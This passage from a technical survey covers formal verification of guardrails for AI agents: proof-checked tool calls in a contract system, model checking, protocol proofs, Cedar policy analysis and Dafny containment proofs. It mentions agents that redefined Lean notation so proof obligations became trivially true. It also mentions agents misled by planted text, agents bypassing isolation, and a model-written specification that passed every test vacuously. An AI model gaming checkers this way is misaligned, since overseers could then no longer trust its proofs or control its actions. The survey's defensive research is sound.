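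$$\mathrm{Obl}_T(i,v) \;:=\; \forall s \in \Sigma_{\mathrm{act}}:\; \big(\mathrm{View}(s) = v \wedge C(s)\big) \Rightarrow \mathcal{A}_T(i,s)$$

For the budget clause, a booking with a maximum charge of $q$ either leaves the committed total unchanged or raises it by $q$, so the agent has to prove that the total plus $q$ is at most €2,000. After the €900 booking, it can prove this for any $q$ up to €1,100. If the agent could see only that the total was between €900 and €1,000, it could prove that a €1,000 booking was safe but not a €1,050 one, since the total might reach €2,050.

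### Changes while the agent prepares its proof

Writing and checking a proof takes time, and the state may change in the meantime. The Airlock keeps running a control routine during this period, which waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. Each request names the view that the agent used and the number of control steps, $n$, that its proof allows for. If $D_{\mathrm{ctrl}}^{\le n}(s,s')$ means that at most $n$ control steps could lead from $s$ to $s'$, the obligation becomes

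$$\mathrm{Obl}_T^{\le n}(i,v) \;:=\; \forall s,s' \in \Sigma_{\mathrm{act}}:\; \big(\mathrm{View}(s) = v \wedge C(s) \wedge D_{\mathrm{ctrl}}^{\le n}(s,s')\big) \Rightarrow \mathcal{A}_T(i,s')$$

The request expires after $n$ steps, or as soon as another of the agent's calls runs. A larger $n$ gives the agent more time but requires it to prove more.

The control routine also has to act early enough. Ciliberto and colleagues describe an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget $B$. Let $b$ be the bill so far, $r$ the highest rate at which it can grow, and $h$ the time needed to stop the jobs. The contract requires $b + rh \le B$, which reserves enough money for a shutdown. The routine may wait for a period $p$ only if

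$$b + r(p + h) \le B$$

Suppose the budget is €100, the rate is €2 a minute, a shutdown takes five minutes and each wait lasts one minute. The routine can wait while the bill is at most €88, and it stops the jobs if the bill is higher. The bill is then at most €90, and the shutdown adds at most €10.

### Why the records stay within the contract

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction over the operations the Airlock runs.

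The control routine starts the contract only in a state that obeys the clauses. Suppose an operation begins in such a state. If it is a control step, the parties have checked in advance that it keeps the clauses. If it is a call, the Airlock has accepted a proof that covers the call's actual starting state, so every resulting state in the tool's model obeys the clauses. If the model is complete, it includes the states that really occur. In both cases, the next operation therefore also begins in a state that obeys the clauses.

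Nothing guarantees that the agent will finish the work, but another theorem limits the contract to three outcomes: it never starts, it ends in the agreed payment after the goal holds, or it ends in the agreed termination. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

Ciliberto and colleagues have written their definitions and proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked the reasoning. The Airlock also uses Lean for the agent's proofs, and it has to construct each proof obligation itself from the contract's fixed definitions. If it accepted the obligation as text from the agent, the agent could redefine the notation so that the obligation meant just "true". Agents have already done this to a system for submitting Lean proofs.

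### From records to the world

So far, the theorem covers only the recorded state. The family wants its actual spending to stay within €2,000, and that requires a link between the records and the world. Let $w$ be the real situation, including the charges on the account, and let $\rho(w,s)$ mean that state $s$ describes $w$ correctly. Let $\mathrm{Safe}(w)$ mean that the situation is one the parties want to guarantee. The link depends on four assumptions:

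- Coverage means that a tool's model includes everything that can happen to the state during a call. If $E_T(i,s,s')$ means that a real call can lead from $s$ to $s'$, then $E_T(i,s,s') \Rightarrow D_T(i,s,s')$ for every call that the model covers. It fails if a retry adds two entries to the ledger and the model allows only one.
- Fidelity means that a correct description stays correct. If $\rho(w,s)$ holds and a call leads to $w'$ and $s'$, then $\rho(w',s')$ holds too. The description must also be correct when the contract starts.
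- Adequacy means that obeying the clauses is enough: $\rho(w,s) \wedge C(s) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(w)$. It fails if the family wants the €2,000 limit to include the visa fee but the clause counts only hotels.
- Isolation means that the agent can act only through calls that the Airlock runs. It fails if the agent has its own copy of the payment card's number.

Coverage and the earlier theorem imply that $C(s)$ holds at every moment, and fidelity implies $\rho(w,s)$. Adequacy then implies $\mathrm{Safe}(w)$ from these two facts. With isolation, this holds for every agent. The argument also assumes that the proof checker accepts only true statements and that the Airlock runs as specified.

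### A hidden fee

The paper's payment ledger shows how a correct record can become false. Before each payment, the Airlock records an entry $j$ with a spending limit $r_j$. It then asks the payment provider to issue a payment instruction, such as a single-use virtual card, with a limit $u_j$. Let $a_j$ be the amount that merchants actually charge under that instruction. The ledger describes the account correctly when

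$$a_j \le u_j \le r_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

The contract requires $\sum_j r_j \le 2000$. Adding up the inequalities gives

$$\sum_j a_j \;\le\; \sum_j u_j \;\le\; \sum_j r_j \;\le\; 2000$$

so actual spending stays within the budget, and adequacy is a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose the agent books three nights with limits of €900, €530 and €530. The ledger shows a total of €1,960, and every proof is correct. If the provider then adds a €20 fee to each payment on top of its limit, the family pays €2,020, but the ledger still shows €1,960.

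The fidelity assumption fails because $a_j \le u_j$ is now false and the ledger no longer describes the account. Coverage still holds because the model allows the ledger to stay unchanged. Adequacy also holds, since it guarantees safety only when the records are correct. Isolation holds because the agent did nothing outside the Airlock.

The answer would differ if the parties had agreed only that the ledger lists every instruction and its limit, not that charges stay within the limit. The ledger would still be correct after the fees, so fidelity would hold. Adequacy would fail, because a ledger within the budget would no longer imply spending within the budget.

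If the provider may exceed its limits by a known amount, the Airlock can include that amount in each entry. With a €20 allowance, the first two bookings take up €920 and €550, which leaves €530. A third booking with a €530 limit would need €550, so the agent cannot prove that booking safe and has to find a room for at most €510. No proof can protect the family if the provider can add unlimited fees.

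The Airlock reserves the money before it sends a request, as Zhu and Wang's budget system does. Each entry also stays in the ledger after the contract closes, so it covers charges that arrive later.

Similarly, an authentic booking confirmation proves that the booking service sent it, but the hotel may cancel later. If the Airlock pays the agency because it holds three confirmations, the family may still end up without rooms. The payment is justified only if the hotels keep confirmed rooms until a stated time and the Airlock pays before then.

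### When the agent has another way to act

Suppose the agent can also use the payment account directly and spends €2,500 while the control routine is running. Isolation has failed, and at least one of the other assumptions must fail with it:

- If the ledger does not change, it no longer describes the account, so fidelity fails.
- If the ledger changes to show the €2,500, it violates the budget clause. Either the control routine's model left out this change, and coverage fails, or the model included it, and the routine never had a valid guarantee of keeping the contract.
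- If the ledger still counts as a correct description and still obeys the clauses, adequacy fails.

A designer could keep the agent's direct access and include all the possible effects of that access in every tool's model. But if those effects include overspending, no call could satisfy its obligation, so the Airlock would refuse every call.

Isolation avoids this by removing the access. The agent runs in a container or a small virtual machine. It has no credentials, and its only network connection, if the contract allows one, is to the company that runs its model. Using the same method as proofs of noninterference, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that anything that can happen during a call under this isolation could also happen with none of the agent's processes running. In symbols, $E_T^{\alpha} \subseteq E_T^{0}$ for every agent $\alpha$, where $E_T^{0}$ contains the effects that are possible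 without an agent. Engineers can therefore test coverage and fidelity for each tool without considering the agent, and the results apply to all agents.

Complete isolation is sufficient but not always necessary. An agent may have direct access to a service if the models include everything the access allows and none of it can break the contract.

### Who answers for each assumption?

Different parties have to support different assumptions. The Airlock's operator can show that the agent has no other network route, but only the payment provider can promise to respect spending limits, and only the hotel can promise to keep a room. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that, before signing, the parties write down each assumption and decide whether to prove it, reduce the risk through tests or monitoring, accept the risk, or make a named party responsible for the assumption, which does not make it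 true.

Much of this work is reusable. A payment module could contain the tool, its model, the proofs about the ledger and the promises the provider must keep. The parties to another contract could combine it with a booking module, as long as neither module's tools cause changes that the other's models leave out. The parties would still have to prove that their own clauses give the protection they want.

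### Proofs or policies?

A policy engine, such as the monitor in Agenra or OBPE, uses fixed rules to decide whether a call may run. Whoever writes the rules must ensure that everything the rules allow is safe. In PC2, the parties write down only what must stay true and what each tool can do, and the agent must justify each action.

This gives the agent more freedom. A rule that limits each of the three nights to €600 keeps the trip within €2,000, but it forbids one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which cost €1,900 in total. PC2 allows that plan. A policy engine that keeps a running total could allow it too, so the example is unfair to policy engines. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that an engine can enforce the exact obligation if a program can decide whether it is met and someone has worked out the rule.

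They show more generally that no safe rule based on the same view and models can allow a call whose obligation is false. PC2's test is therefore the most permissive one that is still safe. If no program can decide the obligation in every case, any safe policy engine must refuse some calls that PC2 would allow with a proof. But the agent has to find that proof before the request expires, or the safe call does not run.

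The parties also have more to write, and they may leave out a requirement. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so every call could obey the contract and still produce a useless trip. The paper suggests using AI models to draft clauses and look for such omissions. Clauses that depend on a model's judgement can also be manipulated. For example, a hotel could word its description to get a higher rating from the model.

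Ciliberto and colleagues have not measured how often agents find the proofs they need, how long this takes or how many tasks they complete. For spending limits, approved recipients and other rules that a program can easily check, a policy engine is likely to give the same protection with fewer resources. PC2 is more attractive when two parties do not trust each other's agents, or when many different plans are safe and nobody can list them in advance. The current theorems cover one agent under one contract, and a second paper is meant to cover subcontracts and several agents that share resources.

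## Which verification methods establish these properties?

Lean has checked the central proofs behind Agenra, PC2 and LLMbda. Most other guarantees for agents rest on handwritten arguments, searches of small models or tests. No single method suits every property. Checking for a race between two agents requires a search through the possible orders of events, while proving a rule about delegation chains of any length requires induction.

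### Searching every state

A model checker is a program that starts from a system's initial state, works out every state that one step can lead to, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. It tests an invariant in each state. If the invariant fails, the checker prints the steps that led to that state.

Take the user who allows one purchase and has two agents looking for offers. Let $a$ be the number of purchases still available and $m$ the number of items bought. The limit is the invariant $m \le 1$. Suppose each agent checks that $a = 1$ in one step, then buys the item and sets $a$ to zero in another. The checker finds this sequence:

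| Step | $a$ | $m$ | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | Has not checked | Has not checked |
| Agent 1 checks | 1 | 0 | May buy | Has not checked |
| Agent 2 checks | 1 | 0 | May buy | May buy |
| Agent 1 buys | 0 | 1 | Has bought | May buy |
| Agent 2 buys | 0 | 2 | Has bought | Has bought |

The model has nine reachable states, and only the one in the last row violates the invariant. If the check and the purchase happen in a single step, there are three reachable states and no violation. Ordinary tests could miss the fault for a long time, because it occurs only when both checks fall within the same short interval.

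With $k$ agents, the faulty version has $3^k$ reachable states, or about 3.5 billion for 20 agents. People therefore check small models, and the result applies only to the model they checked. For example, if the user allowed two purchases and each agent bought one item, two agents could never break the limit, so the race would appear only in a model with at least three agents.

Patil used this method on the service that signs delegations between government agents. The model is in TLA+, and a checker called TLC explored two configurations of it, with 368,509 and 2,744,789 states. It found no violation of six properties:

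- no agent passes on more authority than it has;
- policy constraints from the start of a chain stay in force;
- an auditor can trace every action back to the user;
- there is a limit on what agents can do after the service detects a violation;
- agents make only the calls listed under their permissions;
- agents return only permitted types of output.

Patil left out the seventh property, that each subtask fits the user's intent, because the check for it is probabilistic.

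Patil calls the six properties "enforced by construction" and compares them to a programming language's type safety, which depends on a correct compiler. The search supports the design within the two configurations, but it does not establish that the prototype, about 350 lines of Python, follows that design. Patil's paper illustrates how the two could differ. Its definition of the output property allows only listed types, while its description of the protocol blocks listed types and allows all others. An output of an unlisted type would violate the definition but pass the check in the protocol description, so a proof about the definition would not cover a program that followed the description.

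A property can also hold without excluding much. The limit on actions after a violation is zero for high-risk tools, because every call needs fresh authorisation. For medium-risk tools, it is whatever the agent can do between two periodic checks for revocation. For low-risk tools, there is no limit, so nothing an agent does could violate the property. Similarly, Patil enumerated all 126 combinations in which an attack evades one to six of the seven properties, and found that at least one property always remained. This follows from evading at most six of seven, and does not show that the remaining property would stop the attack.

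### Attackers who control the network

Symbolic protocol analysis covers attackers who may intercept the messages that carry delegations and revocations. It represents each message as a term, such as $\mathrm{sign}(m, k)$ for message $m$ signed with key $k$, and uses equations to define what anyone can do with these terms. The usual attacker, called the Dolev-Yao attacker, can read, block and replay every message and build new ones from what it has seen, but cannot forge a signature without the key.

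Tamarin is a widely used tool for this analysis. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) explains that Tamarin sets no limit on the number of sessions, messages or agents, so its proofs cover cases that a finite search leaves out. Without these limits, its search may never finish, and an expert may have to guide it.

A basic property for delegation is that a service accepts an action only if the user delegated it earlier. If $@i$ means "at position $i$ in the execution", the property is

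$$\forall u,x,i:\;\; \mathrm{Accept}(u,x)@i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j:\; \mathrm{Delegate}(u,x)@j \,\wedge\, j < i$$

where $u$ is the user and $x$ is the action with its unique identifier. This still allows an attacker to replay a genuine delegation, because the user did issue it. Ruling out a replay takes a second property:

$$\forall u,x,i,k:\;\; \mathrm{Accept}(u,x)@i \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Accept}(u,x)@k \;\Rightarrow\; i = k$$

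*AITH* (Chen, 2026) applies Tamarin to a protocol that gives an agent continuing authority. The user signs one certificate, and a program checks each of the agent's actions against the certificate's limits, without a new signature each time. The user can revoke the certificate, and a hash chain records what happened. Tamarin verified all five of the paper's security theorems against the Dolev–Yao attacker.

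These symbolic proofs treat cryptography as perfect. The protocol uses ML-DSA-87, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, but the proofs would be the same for any signature scheme, including a broken one. Tamarin models the order of events but not the time between them, so Chen's figure of one second for revocation has to be tested by measurement. The claim that the limits leave agents useful also has to be tested this way. In a simulation of 100,000 operations, the system let 79.5% proceed, blocked 14.4% and referred 6.1% to a person.

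The attacker's position matters even more for agents. Someone who misleads an agent through planted text doesn't need to forge anything, because the agent holds a valid credential and sends correct messages. A protocol proof covers this attack only if its formal model lets the attacker use the agent's credential. Chen provides the formal model only on request, so readers cannot readily check which compromises it includes.

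A Tamarin proof may also concern the wrong protocol if the formal model doesn't match the protocol as described. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model turns a written description into a structured draft, and a person reviews the draft before software produces the formal model. The draft lists who generates each value, what each party checks, when each event occurs and which keys an attacker might steal. If Tamarin rejects the formal model, an automatic repair step may fix errors, but it must not weaken the attacker to make the proof succeed.

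The reviewer sees the most doubtful entries first. The priority of an entry is

$$\max(1 - \text{evidence},\; 1 - \text{consistency}) \times \text{impact}$$

where "evidence" measures how directly the description supports the entry, "consistency" measures how well it fits the other entries, and "impact" measures how much an error would matter. An entry with full marks for evidence and consistency gets a priority of zero, however serious a mistake in it would be. If the language model has misread a sentence that it quotes correctly, the reviewer may therefore reach that entry last. Separate checks can still flag some of these errors, such as an event that comes before the check it depends on.

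### Comparing policies

Administrators often need to know whether a new policy allows anything that the old one did not. Cedar, the policy language in Millstone and colleagues' prototype, makes it possible to answer this exactly. A set of Cedar rules allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. An analyser translates each set $P$ into a formula $A_P(\rho,\sigma)$, which is true when $P$ allows request $\rho$ given the stored data $\sigma$ about users and resources. It then asks a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to find a case where

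$$A_{P'}(\rho,\sigma) \wedge \neg A_P(\rho,\sigma)$$

A solution is a request that the new policy, $P'$, allows and the old policy, $P$, does not. If there is no solution, the new policy allows nothing extra, whatever the request or the stored data. Swapping $P$ and $P'$ finds requests that used to succeed but no longer do.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service. Its original rule lets people view photos they own, and public image files. A developer splits this into a permit rule for owners, a permit rule for image files and a forbid rule for private photos:

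$$\text{original: } \text{owner} \vee (\text{image} \wedge \neg\text{private}) \qquad \text{new: } (\text{owner} \vee \text{image}) \wedge \neg\text{private}$$

The analyser reports that the new version is less permissive. The forbid rule overrides both permit rules, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the exception for private photos into the rule for image files makes the two versions equivalent.

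*Cedar* (2024) presents a policy language whose designers chose features that have an exact logical translation. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that five analyses of Cedar policies give correct answers. They determine whether a policy set allows every request, denies every request, allows every request that another set allows, is equivalent to another set, or has no allowed requests in common with another set.

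Each proof covers soundness and completeness. Soundness means that if the analysis finds no problem, none exists for any well-formed request and data. Completeness means that every problem it reports is real. Completeness was harder to prove because the solver can return impossible data, such as a category that contains itself. SymCert removes the contradiction by keeping the solver's answers for the items that the policies can reach and placing all other items outside every category. Zelkova, an earlier Amazon tool for a different policy language, is sound but not complete.

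The proofs assume that the solver is correct. Torlak's team spent 505 hours on the proofs and 158 on the models, including the interface to the solver, but the five analyses built on this work took one more day. On eight example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. In three of the applications, the tool found redundant rules, or rules that other rules made ineffective.

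The analyser compares rules for single requests. It can confirm that a policy always refuses a purchase when a field called "remaining" is zero, but it cannot confirm that anything lowers the field after a purchase. It would therefore miss the race between the two agents.

The analyser also cannot check whether a policy matches what the organisation intended. If the old and new policies both reveal salaries that the organisation meant to hide, the analyser will correctly report that they are equivalent. Millstone and colleagues also note that the analysis covers only Cedar's decisions to permit or forbid, not the filters and masks that their monitor applies. Their released prototype does not run the analysis.

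### Proofs about systems of any size

A proof assistant such as Lean can establish results about infinitely many cases. A person or an AI writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A program verifier such as Dafny works more closely with code. The programmer states what each procedure requires and guarantees, and a solver tries to prove that the code meets those statements. If the solver fails, the programmer adds intermediate steps.

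Verifying a large system requires combining proofs about its parts. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proves in Lean that this can be done for components arranged in a hierarchy. Each component has an invariant and a rule for how its state may change, and it votes on changes that involve other components. A parent checks its children's votes and any conditions on their joint change. If every component and every parent meets its own obligations, the whole hierarchy meets the top-level specification.

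Gopinath also requires a system to be useful. If $L_{\mathrm{sys}}$ is the set of behaviours the system can produce, the requirement is

$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\mathrm{sys}} \subseteq L_{\max}$$

where $L_{\max}$ contains everything permitted and $L_{\min}$ everything the system must be able to do. A system that refuses every request satisfies the second inclusion but not the first. The main theorem concerns the second. For the first, a designer has to show that the system can actually produce each required behaviour.

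### When a language model writes the specification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used Dafny to verify PocketFlow, a small framework for running agents. They model the AI as a procedure with no body, so Dafny must assume that it may return any action. The framework offers four types of action. It must read files only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools and stop after a set number of steps.

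The proof compares two models. $M$ is an abstract system that obeys the policy, and $I$ describes how the framework operates. A relation $R$ links their states, and a relation $Q$ links their effects. For every action $a$ that the AI might choose,

$$(s_M,s_I)\in R \,\wedge\, s_I \xrightarrow{a/e_I} s_I' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists s_M', e_M:\; s_M \xrightarrow{a/e_M} s_M' \,\wedge\, (s_M',s_I')\in R \,\wedge\, (e_M,e_I)\in Q$$

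Here $s \xrightarrow{a/e} s'$ means that action $a$ in state $s$ can cause effect $e$ and lead to state $s'$. Each step of the framework therefore matches a step of the abstract system. A further condition is that if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the matching step of the framework. By induction, every effect of the framework obeys the policy, however long the framework runs.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the framework's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the formal models and the proofs. This creates a risk that the specification merely describes what the code already does. It is easy to prove that code meets such a specification, whether the framework is faulty or correct.

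Moon and Varshney therefore hide the code from the step that writes the safety property. That step receives only a description of the framework's interface and a general template for safety properties. A later step reads the code and builds the detailed model, but it cannot change the property. However, PocketFlow is public, so Claude may have already learned its code during training.

Each result then has to pass three tests before the final proof attempt:

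1. Dafny can parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
2. The proof fails after the software empties it and removes almost all of its main invariant. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand almost nothing.
3. The proof fails after a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

The researchers ran the pipeline on two agent workflows, once with the barrier and once without. Every part passed the tests, and Dafny completed every proof. The template fitted the first workflow, which read files, and the barrier made little difference. The second workflow retrieved documents to answer questions and used data that the template had no field for. With the barrier, the AI recorded this data in an existing field, so the property still restricted the data, but the AI left that field empty when there was no barrier.

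The property had the form "every recorded item is permitted", which is true of an empty record. The proof therefore succeeded and all three tests passed, but nothing restricted the workflow's real data. Moon and Varshney recommend also testing that each property applies to at least one item the system can produce. Four runs are too few to establish how often the barrier helps, but they show that a specification can pass all three tests without restricting any real data.

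Writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. Moon and Varshney's pipeline used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes) in a full run, from reading the code to finishing the proofs, and Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. People spent 505 hours on Torlak's roughly 22,000 lines of proofs, but those proofs cover a whole policy language, whereas PocketFlow offers only four types of action.

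Writing the specification is now the harder part. There is no agreed formal statement of "the agent does only what the user allowed". Someone has to choose the protected effects, describe every tool and write the policy, and Lean or Dafny will accept a proof even if those choices are wrong.

### From the model to the running code

A proof about a model applies to a program only if the program behaves like the model. One way to connect the two is to generate the program from verified source. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, using Dafny to translate verified code into Python. Their guarantee still depends on Dafny's compiler, on Python, and on the code that turns the AI's text into one of the four types of action. It also assumes complete mediation. A framework that offered a general shell command would gain little from the proof, because that action could have almost any effect.

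A second way is to prove that existing code follows the model. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) describes this for protocols, where the proof means that Tamarin's results about the model also hold for the implementation.

Cedar's developers took a third approach, described in *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024). They wrote a model of about 1,700 lines in Lean, proved properties of it, and tested the production code, about 15,700 lines of Rust, against the model. They had considered writing Cedar in Lean and compiling it through C, but few programmers know Lean, and a compiler bug could introduce a security flaw in the C code. They did not prove the Rust code correct directly because the tools for doing so were not yet good enough.

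The proofs establish, among other things, that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, that Cedar denies any request that no permit rule matches, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, including one that could have made the policy validator run forever.

The tests use differential random testing, in which a program generates millions of policies and requests, runs both versions and reports any difference. Together with tests of properties such as "reading back a printed policy gives the same policy", this method found 21 more bugs. Eight were in the parser and formatter, which were not modelled in Lean, so no proof about the Lean model could have found them.

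If one random input exposes a particular bug with probability $q$, $N$ independent inputs all miss it with probability $(1-q)^N$. When $q$ is one in a million, a million tests miss the bug 37% of the time, and ten million about 0.005% of the time. But $q$ depends on how the test generator chooses inputs. Policies and requests generated separately would mostly refer to things that don't exist, and would test little beyond error handling. Cedar's developers therefore generate the data types first, then data that fits them, and then policies and requests about that data. They use a second generator to cover badly formed conditions. Random tests still give weaker protection against an attacker, who can search deliberately for the rare input that exposes a bug.

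Millstone and colleagues also use conformance tests to check that their code matches their model. In their experiment, the mock service still mishandled some of the filters that the monitor had combined, so such tests need to include the service that will run the queries.

Injecting faults deliberately tests whether a protection works when something breaks. Patil simulated a version of the delegation service with three signers, in which a token needs two valid signatures. The system kept working when one signer crashed or produced corrupt signatures, and it refused to issue tokens when two crashed. The simulation tests one of the assumptions behind the TLA+ search, that the signing service stays honest and available.

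Runtime checks can catch a difference that earlier tests missed. In the purchase example, the shop could refuse a second order under the same permission, regardless of the agents' shared count. PC2 goes further and checks a proof before every call. Gopinath proposes a network of Lean programs that would check each other's steps while a system runs, but has not built one, and says it would still need a proof that it matches outside effects. A runtime check works only with the information it receives, so it cannot detect a hidden fee or an action that bypasses the check.

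The table matches the main properties to suitable methods.

| Property | Suitable method | Evidence produced | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Program verifier for the monitor, plus attempts to reach each effect by another route | A proof about the checked route and test results for the others | The inventory omits no route |
| Attenuation | Proof assistant, or model checking for short chains | An inductive proof, or a search of every state in a small model | The code that issues tokens matches the model |
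| Shared budgets and limits on combined actions | Model checking | A sequence that breaks the limit, or a search that finds none | The model includes enough agents, and the real check and update are atomic |
| Authentic delegation and revocation messages | Symbolic protocol analysis | A proof for any number of sessions, or an attack | The cryptography is sound, and the model includes compromised agents |
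| Safe policy revision for single requests | Automated policy analysis | A proof that no request gains access, or a request that does | The data types are accurate, and the original policy was right |
| Policy revision when permissions run out | Simulation checked by a proof assistant | A certificate that all the old work survives | Tools and reviewers respond as before, and a separate check covers safety |
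| Correct narrowing of requests and replies | Proof assistant for the rules, differential tests for the code | A proof about the rules and a record of matching results | The service interprets each changed request as the model does |
| Changes across several services | Model checking with crashes, delays and retries | A search of every order of events in a small model | Each service keeps its promises about retries and cancellation |
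| Noninterference | Proof assistant applied to a whole programming language | A theorem about every program in the language | The labels are correct, and nothing leaks through timing or other side channels |
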